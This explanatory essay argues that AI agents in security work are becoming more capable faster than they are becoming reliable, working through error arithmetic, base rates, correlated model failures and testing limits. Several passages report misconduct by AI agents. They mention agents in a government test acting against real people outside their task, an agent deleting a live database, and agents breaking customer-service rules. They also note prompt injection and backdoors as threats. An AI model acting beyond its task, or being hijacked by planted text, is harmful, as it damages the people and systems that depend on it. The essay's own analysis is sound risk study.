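# Security risks of deploying unreliable AI in security-critical work as its capability reaches human level

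## Security work, human-level AI and the meaning of reliability

Computer security is the work of protecting networks, programs and data from intruders. Much of it requires judgment, such as deciding whether code contains a flaw, whether an alarm means an attack, or whether to disconnect a machine from the network before an attack is confirmed. AI systems now make many of these decisions, and they match or beat skilled professionals at some of them. But they still fail in ways that even their developers often cannot foresee.

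The combination matters most in security-critical domains, meaning work in which a wrong decision can expose, disable or damage systems or people that others depend on. Examples include running a power grid and maintaining software that thousands of companies build on. Many of the AI systems doing this work are agents, which are models that take a series of actions through software tools rather than only answering questions as a simple chatbot does. An agent can read a log, look up the account behind a suspicious entry, lock the account and write up the case before a person has opened the file.

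### Five jobs and their errors

Security staff worry about two kinds of mistake, and how serious each one is depends on the job. In a false positive, someone reports a harmless event or sound code as a threat or flaw. In a false negative, someone misses a real threat or flaw, or judges it harmless.

When an AI searches software for flaws, a false negative leaves a hole open for an attacker, who may be using the same model to look for it. A false positive takes up investigators' time, and how much varies greatly with how easy the claim is to check. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, from July 2026, describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with its model Claude Mythos Preview. One weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other works on a cut-down version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any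 system in use. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack is easy to confirm because anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme for a few hours and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is subtler. A computer-checked proof helps, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem as written is the one that matters.

False negatives are worse when the task is writing patches to fix flaws. If a patch doesn't fix the flaw, the maintainers believe it is fixed and stop looking. A false positive means "repairing" code that was sound, which can break a working program. A patch can also introduce a new flaw. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that AI-written code often contains bugs and can introduce vulnerabilities into programs and security systems.

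A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks and responds to them. Its analysts spend much of their day on triage, sorting alerts into those that need action and those that do not. One false positive takes an analyst a few minutes, but after enough of them analysts stop reading carefully. Marking a real intrusion harmless is worse, because people rarely go back to a closed alert. AI agents now close alerts themselves. In *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, Vuksan (2026) treats the 2023 breach of 3CX, a phone-software maker whose own updates carried malware to its customers, as a warning about fast verdicts.

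Containment follows triage and means isolating machines and locking accounts. A false positive at this stage can do as much damage as an attack. Isolating a healthy office laptop is a nuisance, but a defender who isolates a healthy hospital server causes an outage. A false negative lets the intruder keep moving. Vendors also sell AI for containment. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026), the firm's agent automatically contains high-confidence account threats in Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace.

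Organizations also pay testers to attack them. A false positive can lead an organization to spend money fixing a vulnerability that does not exist, and a false negative gives it a clean report on a network that attackers can still enter. The test itself can also do harm. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident in which agents in one of the British government institute's own tests took sustained action against real people, well outside their task.

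### Where AI stands in December 2026

The same institute builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model can break into them unaided. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. The hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger controls, and its designers planted no way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run by December. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it.

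The tests in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) had three limits: the testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Astra's fastest run still took only 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre titled its own response *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already said in September that Astra had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and that the company planned to limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first.

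Defenders gain from the same abilities. In an August open letter, quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), the signatories argued that AI was already helping defenders fix weaknesses that had built up over years. They also expected more attacks, and more complicated ones, in the coming months.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had already reported the findings to the US government, and they see no immediate threat to the public. The findings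 do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which rest on different mathematics. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had expected.

The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reported that on December 2 the US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" in its own notice, while a joint statement by the agency and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both can be true if the danger is serious but some way off.

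The discoveries are strong evidence of what these models can do, but much weaker evidence of how far anyone can trust a model with routine work. A mathematical discovery counts once someone has confirmed it, however many wrong ideas came first, and the companies did not say how many there were. Wrong answers matter more when a system sorts alerts, because they go straight into the day's work.

"Human level" has no single meaning in security. Bengio and colleagues call AI capabilities "jagged", meaning that a system may excel at a hard task and fail at one that looks easier, such as recovering from a basic error partway through a long task. Security tasks also differ in how much feedback they give. Breaking into a simulated network shows quickly whether a step has worked, so a model can try another, while an analyst who wrongly closes an alert may hear nothing for months. The phrase also doesn't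 specify whether the human is a trainee or the best specialist in the field. Nor does it specify whether the comparison is of averages or of worst mistakes, and a model can beat the average analyst's score but still make an error that no analyst would.

### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do at its best or on average, and developers usually report it as a success rate on a set of tasks. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably the system does what its users intend, and how limited the harm is when it fails.

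Suppose two systems each sort 90% of alerts correctly. The first always fails on the same tenth, such as alerts from one old type of industrial controller, while the second fails on a different tenth each day. A SOC that knows about the first system's weakness can send the controller alerts to a person and leave the rest to the system. The second system's errors have no such pattern, so catching them means rechecking every alert. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point, that only consistent failures allow targeted repairs and guardrails.

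The contrast slightly overstates the first system's advantage. An attacker who discovers its blind spot before the SOC does can exploit it every time. Repeated runs can partly remedy the second system's errors. If the errors are independent between runs, taking the majority verdict of three runs lowers the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. This does not help with an action such as wiping a disk, which nobody can undo after the first run.

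Rabanser and colleagues accept that a system that was always right would also be perfectly consistent, which would make the distinction pointless. But they argue that models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and will probably stay so, because researchers keep devising harder tests as the models improve. Something similar seems likely in security, because a team that has seen AI handle the easy work well has good reason to give it harder work.

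Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions, which they drew from aviation, nuclear power and other fields with long experience of dangerous failures, and they give formulas for measuring each:

- Consistency: the system behaves the same way when the same task comes up again under the same conditions.
- Robustness: it keeps working when a tool times out, a data format changes or someone words an instruction differently.
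- Predictability: its stated confidence tells users when it is likely to be wrong.
- Safety, in a narrow sense: when it does fail, the harm stays within bounds.

A rule that an agent may lock accounts only when it is highly confident, for example, protects nobody unless the agent is also predictable.

Bengio and colleagues use "reliability" more loosely, to mean how far a system works as its developer or user intends, so any ordinary mistake makes a system less reliable. In February 2026 they judged that AI systems had generally become more reliable in this sense over the previous year but still commonly made mistakes on complex tasks. They also concluded that no combination of methods yet ensured the high reliability that critical domains require.

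### Three kinds of security risk

In January 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, asked companies and researchers how to secure AI agents. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (docket NIST-2025-0035), the agency named three kinds of risk that come from the AI model and set aside the weaknesses that agents share with all software, such as faulty login systems.

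AI models can create three kinds of security risk. The first is attack by an outsider, who may corrupt the data a model learns from, or may plant text in a web page or email that an agent later reads and treats as an instruction (prompt injection). The second is a backdoor, a hidden behavior that someone deliberately built into the model. The third is harm from what NIST calls "uncompromised models", which nobody has tampered with but which can still endanger the confidentiality, availability or integrity of the systems they work on. They might expose secrets, stop systems from running, or make data incorrect.

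NIST's examples of this last risk were models that pursue the wrong objective, or that satisfy the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), written by the researchers who conducted the reliability study, interprets the risk more broadly. It argues that an agent can be a threat without having bad objectives, because it can do damage simply by behaving differently each time it runs. One of its examples is an airline's agent that approves a refund on three out of five identical requests. Calling that a security problem stretches the term, though the airline does end up enforcing its policy at random. The other example, an agent that deletes a company's live database, is clearly a security problem, because the company loses its data whether the cause is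 an attack or a mistake.

The main concern here is harm from models that no attacker has compromised. Attacks still matter because an attacker looking for a system's weak points will find unreliable behavior that ordinary testing misses.

### Advice and automation

A failure matters more when AI automates a task, because its output is the final action, than when it advises a person who reviews the output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that coding assistants spread so widely despite their mistakes because programmers read the suggestions first. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest "may be a useful assistant yet an unacceptable autonomous ...".

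Depending on how companies set it up, the same model may only recommend locking an account at one company and lock it directly at another. The distinction between recommending and acting is also less clear in practice, since someone who approves several hundred recommendations a day is hardly reviewing them.

The Princeton researchers thought that agents acting alone in critical infrastructure would probably need a success rate between 99.9% and 99.999%, and in March 2026 they saw no agent that came close. Over 100,000 decisions, a 90% success rate means 10,000 errors, 99.9% means 100, and 99.999% means one.

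The damage from each error depends on where the agent works. Bengio and colleagues list three factors: how critical the systems it touches are, what it can reach, and what it has permission to do. They were considering the more extreme case of AI escaping human control, but the list applies equally well to ordinary mistakes. An agent that is only allowed to read logs does no damage when it is wrong, unless someone acts on its conclusions. Having a second agent check the first helps less than it might seem, because two agents built on the same model may fail on the same cases.

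## Why better AI can raise the total risk: the argument and its arithmetic

An AI system can make fewer mistakes per decision than the one it replaced and still do more harm in total, because organizations tend to give a better system more work, more freedom and more access. Whether it does depends on four quantities:

expected harm = decisions made × error rate × share of errors nobody catches × average damage per uncaught error

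Suppose a company uses an AI model to sort 100 alerts a day. The model gets 10% of them wrong and reviewers catch 90% of its mistakes, so one wrong decision a day takes effect. A newer model gets only 1% wrong. The company gives it 10,000 alerts a day and stops reviewing its decisions, so 100 wrong decisions a day take effect.

| Arrangement | Decisions a day | Error rate | Errors nobody catches | Uncaught errors a day |
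|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, with review | 100 | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| New model, same work, no review | 100 | 1% | 100% | 1 |
| New model, more work, no review | 10,000 | 1% | 100% | 100 |

In the middle row, the company drops its reviewers but gives the new model no extra work. The model's lower error rate offsets the loss of review, so the whole increase in the last row comes from the higher volume. To get back to one uncaught error a day at that volume without review, the company would need a model that errs once in 10,000 decisions.

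Total harm rises only if exposure grows faster than the error rate falls. Exposure covers the other three quantities in the formula: the volume of decisions, the autonomy that lets errors go unnoticed, and the access that determines how much damage each error does. If each new model halves the error rate while exposure triples, harm grows by 50% with every model. If exposure grows by only 50%, harm falls by 25%.

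Exposure does not have to grow as AI improves. The volume of work is also limited. Once a model sorts every alert a company receives, further improvement lowers the harm unless the company also widens the model's access. The danger may therefore be greatest while organizations are still handing work over to AI.

Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, explains why access is likely to widen. Some engineers want AI agents to respond first when software breaks, with people stepping in only if the agents get stuck. Agents can't repair anything without permission to act, so teams will grant it. Hochstein expects this to work in many cases, but eventually an incident will be too hard for the agents, and they may make it worse before anyone steps in. People would then face both the original fault and the agents' failed repairs, perhaps while the agents were still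 trying. This is a forecast without data, but it identifies a way for average damage to rise as the error rate falls, since the errors that remain are in the hardest cases.

Average damage is also the hardest of the four quantities to estimate, because rare disasters can account for most of it. If most uncaught errors cost $100 but one in 10,000 costs $10 million, the rare errors add $1,000 to the average and the rest add about $100. A company could see thousands of $100 errors and still know very little about its risk.

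### Rare attacks and false alarms

A single error rate doesn't distinguish missed attacks from false alarms, and that distinction matters a lot when attacks are rare. In security, the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are real threats, is usually tiny.

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), assumed a small computer network with a million log records and two intrusions a day. Each intrusion leaves traces in about ten records, so about 20 records in the million come from an intruder. A detector that flags 99% of those records and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest would raise about 20 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so about 2% of its alarms would be real.

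Better detection barely helps, since even if a detector caught every intrusion, only 2% of its alarms would be real at the same false-alarm rate. For two-thirds of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000. Axelsson doubted that operators would tolerate anything much worse than that. He had no experiments from computer security, but studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. He also cited 1948 advice that burglars should tackle an alarm system during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

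His figures are assumptions about a network of the 1990s, but the effect doesn't depend on them. The effect also makes accuracy scores hard to interpret. A triage system that closed all 1,020 of those alerts would be right 98% of the time and would miss every intrusion.

A good AI model can do much better. If it judged 95% of the real alerts and 95% of the false ones correctly, it would wrongly close one real alert and pass on about 19 real alerts and 50 false ones, which an analyst could read in full. Base rates are therefore a reason to want better AI for triage. They become a hazard when a company lets the alarm trigger containment automatically, because a thousand false alarms then cause a thousand needless lockouts or disconnections.

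### Long tasks

An agent makes many decisions in sequence, so small error rates compound. If a task takes 100 steps and each independently succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For the whole task to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.99% of the time.

Ord (2025) found in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a model of this kind fitted real results fairly well. He used data from METR, a research organization that measures AI systems by how long their tasks take skilled people. In his model, an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of a certain length would reach 99% only on tasks about one-seventieth as long. Each further "nine"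 of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, requires tasks about a tenth as long.

Ord withdrew the model nine months later. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the risk of failure appeared to fall as a task continued. If so, agents would do better than the original model predicted on very long tasks and worse on short ones. Two curves fitted the data about equally well, but their estimates of the task length an agent could complete 99% of the time differed by a factor of 20. METR usually reports capability scores at a 50% success rate, so this gap is a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer reliability from them.

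Risk may not actually fall as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of this kind cannot show whether it does. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, agents fail the hard ones early, and the runs that last are mostly on easy tasks. Risk then appears to fall even if it is constant within every task. Zhao also ran four experiments on two open models, using an artificial task that a program could check step by step. Asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, even though those steps were the same in both versions. Much of this effect came from the longer lists in the instructions.

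*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes an effect it calls self-conditioning, in which a model that sees its own earlier mistakes becomes more likely to make more. The paper reviews failed runs on three agent tests and classifies between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the test, as fitting this pattern, though it warns that identifying the wrong step is a matter of judgment. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats the independence of errors as a useful but unconfirmed starting assumption, and reports that runs tend to end either well or very badly.

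The 37% success rate is therefore an illustration. The actual rate will be higher if the agent notices and repairs its mistakes, and lower if it builds on them. The success rate also doesn't directly measure harm. An agent that fails to finish an investigation wastes some time, but one that deletes the wrong logs while completing it does damage that the success rate may not reflect.

### Shared failure

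Many organizations now buy the same few models. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance per day of wrongly disconnecting an important server. If the errors are independent, about ten companies have an outage each day. If all the companies use one model and it misreads the same routine software update everywhere, there are no outages for 99 days on average, and then all 1,000 companies have one on the same day. The expected number of outages is the same in both cases, but the damage is probably much worse in the second, because the companies' suppliers are down too and there are too few specialists to help everyone at once.

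No single buyer has much reason to prevent this. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each user and still leave everyone worse off than noisier, independent judgments would (summarized in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, 2026).

Buying from different developers may help less than it seems, because their models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*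 (2025) compared 130 models and also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 questions, although the models may have seen some of the answers in training. None of these tests involved security work.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, dispute what such numbers mean. Even unrelated models will agree to some extent, because both will tend to fail on hard questions and succeed on easy ones. When they adjusted for difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. But they also found that this adjustment can hide real similarity, because if all the models in a comparison share a blind spot, the questions it affects are counted as hard.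 They could not tell from their data whether difficulty or shared blind spots explained the agreement.

A defender's first concern is that the models fail together, whatever the reason. Software engineers had this problem decades ago, when they hoped that teams writing the same program separately would make different mistakes. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 such programs, run on a million test inputs, failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that this happens even when the teams are independent, because some inputs are harder for everyone. The cause still matters when choosing a remedy. A model with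 different training might not share a blind spot that came from training data, but it would probably still struggle with an alert that is hard for any system to read.

### Unfamiliar errors

Reviewers catch mistakes partly because they know where to look. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, point out that society has long experience designing checks for human error. Casinos rotate their dealers because people get careless doing one task for too long, and hospitals count surgical instruments after an operation. Human mistakes cluster at the edge of what someone knows, and people make more of them when tired and often admit doubt. According to Schneier and Sanders, language models' mistakes are spread almost at random across topics, and the models are equally confident whether right or wrong.

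In the formula, this raises the share of errors nobody catches. A senior analyst checking a trainee's work can skim the easy cases and slow down for the difficult ones. An analyst who reviewed an AI's work the same way would miss an error in an easy case. Reviewers may also pay less attention as errors become rarer. Later experiments with analysts measure this effect directly.

The contrast has limits. Schneier and Sanders themselves note that some odd behavior of language models is rather human, such as giving different answers when someone rewords a question. They were also writing about the models of early 2025, and newer models may make fewer absurd mistakes. Hochstein, however, expects more capable agents to become harder for people to predict, because their behavior will grow more complex without growing more human. The claim that errors fall at random is also in some tension with the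 claim that different models share errors. They can both be true if the errors look random to people but follow patterns in the models that reviewers cannot see.

### What testing can show

A company could try to settle the matter by testing the system before expanding its role, but this would take many tests. If a system fails each trial with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. After *n* trials with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on *p* is the value at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time. That value is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

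3,000 trials without a failure support a claim that the system fails less than once in 1,000 decisions. Supporting a claim of less than once in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure, or about 474,000 with one failure. These two failure rates are the ends of the range that the Princeton researchers suggested for agents acting alone in critical infrastructure.

Rare attacks make this harder still. If 2% of alerts are real, 300,000 alerts contain only 6,000 attacks, and catching all 6,000 shows only that the system misses fewer than 1 in 2,000. To show that it misses fewer than 1 in 100,000, testers would need 300,000 real attacks, or 15 million alerts at the same 2% rate.

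Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, were concerned with flight controls, which had to meet a far stricter standard of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy of such a system until its first expected failure would take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Security work rarely requires such a low failure rate, and a company that handles 10,000 alerts a day sees 300,000 in a month.

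Faster computers have also helped by letting engineers simulate very large numbers of tests, as Littlewood and Strigini observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They also said they had never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing could prove, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. But as tests become easier to run, more of the doubt is about whether the simulation is realistic and the scoring is right. Scoring is an obstacle in a SOC because someone has to establish the true answer for each alert. At five minutes per alert, scoring 300,000 alerts would take one person about 12 years of full-time work.

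The tests also have to resemble the work. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same program can be much more reliable at one site than at another, so a vendor's results may not hold on a customer's network. Attackers make this worse because they choose the inputs and have no reason to choose typical ones.

AI models are often updated after they have been tested. In the 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that repairing a fault after a long test might introduce a new fault of any severity. The only way they saw to gain confidence in the repaired program was to run it for a long time again. An update to an AI model usually changes far more than one repair does, and the customer may have no way to see what changed.

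A record of successful updates is only modest evidence that the next one will succeed. For someone who starts with no opinion about a development method, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next product succeeds at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *n* successes in a row. After ten successful updates, that is 11/12, or about 92%. The formula makes the favorable assumption that the updates resemble one another. When a vendor replaces the model, the old evidence keeps some value, but a bound of 1 in 100,000 doesn't apply to the new model until someone has repeated enough of the tests.

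### Human error and human review

Any argument that compares AI with perfection is open to the objection that people make mistakes too. In the first example, an unreviewed model with a 1% error rate did as well on 100 alerts as a reviewed model with a 10% error rate. If unaided analysts also got 10% wrong and nobody checked them, replacing them with the new model on the same work, with the same access, would cut errors by 90%. Exposure would not have grown, so the condition for rising risk would not hold.

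The objection also applies to the larger volume. Before the company gave the model 10,000 alerts a day, perhaps nobody read the other 9,900. If 2% of those were real, the company was missing 198 attacks a day, and a model with a 1% error rate would miss about two. But it would also mistake about 97 harmless alerts for attacks. If the model only sends suspicious alerts to an analyst, those 97 errors take a few hours to check and the company is much safer than before. If it shuts down a machine each time, the company has 97 new outages a day to weigh against the attacks it stops. The raw count of 100 uncaught errors is the same in both cases, so any real estimate has to treat missed attacks and false alarms separately.

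Human review can also make detection worse. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a network in which an analyst reviews alerts from three layers of AI-assisted detection. When the analyst had time to review only 12% of the alerts, the system acted on 97.1% of attacks and 12.6% of harmless events. When the analyst reviewed all of them, false alarms fell to 0.7% of harmless events, but detection fell to 88.5% of attacks.

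The three layers together flag 98.4% of attacks, and the analyst recognizes 90% of the real attacks among the alerts. Multiplying the two gives a detection rate of 88.5%. In this model, an analyst can dismiss an alert but cannot find an attack that the layers missed, so any analyst who dismisses some real attacks lowers detection. In the model, the system also acts successfully on every alert that nobody reviews.

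Aljumaily and colleagues chose all the inputs as illustrations, including the analyst's 90%, and did not check the model against a real SOC. They acknowledge that the result would shift toward more human review if automated responses sometimes failed. They also assume that the analyst picks alerts at random, whereas a real analyst would start with the most serious ones.

Even if its assumptions are right, the model gives little reason to drop review. If 2% of events are attacks, as it assumes, full review of 10,000 events lets about 17 more attacks through than no review but prevents about 1,170 needless responses. Leaving aside the analyst's wages, full review is worth having unless a missed attack costs roughly 70 times as much as a needless response. Aljumaily and colleagues recommend an intermediate level of review. But with the alarm thresholds fixed, both error rates change linearly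 as review increases, so for any given costs the best choice would be either full review or none. The model does show that a reviewer who wrongly dismisses one real attack in ten also introduces errors, which a calculation omits if it assumes review has no downside.

### Can a system catch its own errors?

A more capable system might catch some of its own mistakes, which would lower the share that go uncaught. In the example with 10,000 alerts, a self-check that caught 90% of the errors would reduce the uncaught ones from 100 to 10. To match the old arrangement, it would have to catch 99%, leaving only one.

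Shared errors are the main obstacle. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers and found that a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. The effect was often stronger when the judge and the model it graded came from the same company. The problem is likely to be even worse when a model checks its own work.

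Adding more copies of a model and taking a majority vote offers much less protection than it would if the copies' errors were independent. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested ten copies of one model forecasting together and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.68. *N* forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of *r* are worth about *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) independent forecasters, so the ten copies were worth about 1.4. The group was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy, which was right 70.2% of the time.

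Schneier and Sanders are more hopeful about repetition. They suggest asking a model the same question in slightly different ways and combining the answers, which would be hard to do with a person, who would get annoyed. They also think that having a model double-check its work helps somewhat, though it may make up a plausible explanation for a wrong answer.

Self-checking is much stronger when the check doesn't depend on the model's judgment, such as when an agent tries to exploit a flaw it believes it has found. The objection therefore holds for jobs with quick feedback, such as finding flaws, but is weak for triage and containment.

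### The cost of refusing AI

If attackers use AI and defenders don't, the defenders will fall behind. The formula leaves this out because it counts only the harm from a system's own mistakes. A company choosing whether to use AI needs to compare the total harm with and without it, including harm from attacks that succeed because nobody stopped them in time. A system that adds some errors can still be the safer choice if it prevents enough of those attacks.

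More attacks would also raise the base rate of intrusions. With ten times as many intrusions in Axelsson's network, about 17% of alarms would be real instead of 2%. Automatic responses would then be easier to justify, although five out of six would still act on harmless activity.

The objection is a strong reason to use AI, but a company can do so without giving up review or granting wide access. Speed matters most in the minutes after an intrusion begins, when waiting for approval could let the attacker reach other machines. A company can allow its agent to lock an ordinary account at once, since an administrator can unlock it a few minutes later, and still require a person's approval before the agent wipes a disk or shuts down a hospital server. This limits the average damage, but the response to a real attack on the hospital server may be delayed until someone can approve it.

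## Repeated tests of reliability as models improve

Most published scores for AI agents come from running each task once, under fixed conditions, and counting the successes. Such a score does not show whether the agent would succeed at the same task tomorrow, or if someone reworded the request. To find out, Rabanser and colleagues ran the same tasks repeatedly, changing one condition at a time. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released from early 2024 to mid-2026.

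The version they published at ICML, a machine learning conference, covers newer models than their March letter to NIST did. It also corrects a mistake in how an earlier preprint calculated consistency, so the preprint's consistency figures may be wrong.

### How the tests worked

Rabanser and colleagues used two existing sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files, at three levels of difficulty. In τ-bench, agents deal with simulated airline customers who want refunds, changed bookings or cancellations. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys.

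Each model tried every task five times under the same conditions. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions in five ways, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, or changed details such as date formats. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was. Another AI model judged whether the agent had broken any rules, for example by changing a booking without checking the customer's identity.

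Where a model allowed it, the study set its temperature to zero to remove deliberate randomness from its answers. Agents still varied from run to run, because busy servers do the arithmetic in slightly different ways. An agent may need some randomness to do its best work, so the study may overstate how consistent agents are in ordinary use.

### What the scores mean

For each task, outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. The formula compares the spread of the results with the largest possible spread, which occurs when half the runs succeed.

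| Successes in five runs | *p* | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.04 |

An agent that fails a task all five times also scores 1, because its results are perfectly repeatable. The measure is therefore of little use without the accuracy score.

An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has only a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row (0.9⁵), and its expected consistency score over five runs is about 0.71. An agent that always fails the same tenth of the tasks and always completes the rest has the same accuracy but a consistency score of 1.

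The first agent has a 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so the model could be almost certain to get into a network. It could still be a poor choice for defending one, because a hospital that lets an agent decide which machines to disconnect needs it to be right every time.

With only five runs, an agent whose attempts were coin flips would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because some results would be lopsided by luck. A low score above zero may therefore be no better than chance.

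The researchers also measured whether an agent took the same kinds of action on each run, whether it took them in the same order, and whether it used similar amounts of time and money. This consistency matters to anyone who has to audit an agent's work or plan around it. An agent that needs three tool calls on one run and 47 on the next may delay an urgent investigation even if it gets the right answer both times.

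Robustness is accuracy under disturbed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when its tools fail scores 0.75. A weak agent can still score 1, for example by succeeding on 30% of tasks under both conditions.

Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. A calibrated agent is right 90% of the time when it claims 90% confidence. An agent discriminates well if its confidence is higher when it is right than when it is wrong. Discrimination is measured as the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A triage agent that states 90% confidence for every alert and is right on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but a SOC could not use its confidence to decide which alerts to recheck, because it is the same for all of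 them. Rabanser and colleagues also use the Brier score, which reflects both calibration and discrimination.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out because averages hide rare disasters, but their separate safety score can hide them too. It multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by how serious the breaches are, and subtracts the result from 1. A serious breach counts as 1 and a minor one as 0.25, so an agent that commits a serious breach in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor breach in 4%. The two agents are very different for a company deciding what to let an agent access.

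### What improved and what did not

Over 24 months of releases, models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, even among the latest models. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behavior easier, though they can't rule out other causes, such as differences in difficulty. If they are right, an agent that follows a fixed containment procedure may become reliable sooner than one that investigates an unfamiliar intrusion.

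Consistency was low in every model. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. Across attempts, they tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and the researchers attributed this to larger models having more ways to solve a problem. For most models, the cost of a run was also less predictable on GAIA's harder tasks.

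In the robustness tests, most models coped well with failed tools and changed data formats, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. The newest models handled rewording modestly better. In a security operations center, two analysts who made the same request in different words might get different outcomes.

Calibration improved noticeably, and Claude models did especially well. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, and it got worse in some of the most recent models. This is a problem for the common plan of letting an agent handle the cases where its confidence is high and sending the rest to a person. Good calibration lets a company estimate how many errors to expect, but the plan also requires the agent's confidence to be lower on the cases it gets wrong.

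*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, describes a study of ten agents in which making more attempts at a task did not reliably help, because the agents could not tell which attempt had worked. Much of the review's evidence comes from older models.

Rule-breaking became much less common. For each developer, the most capable model had the best compliance score, and most of the remaining breaches were of low or moderate severity. The most common breaches were wrong charges and refunds.

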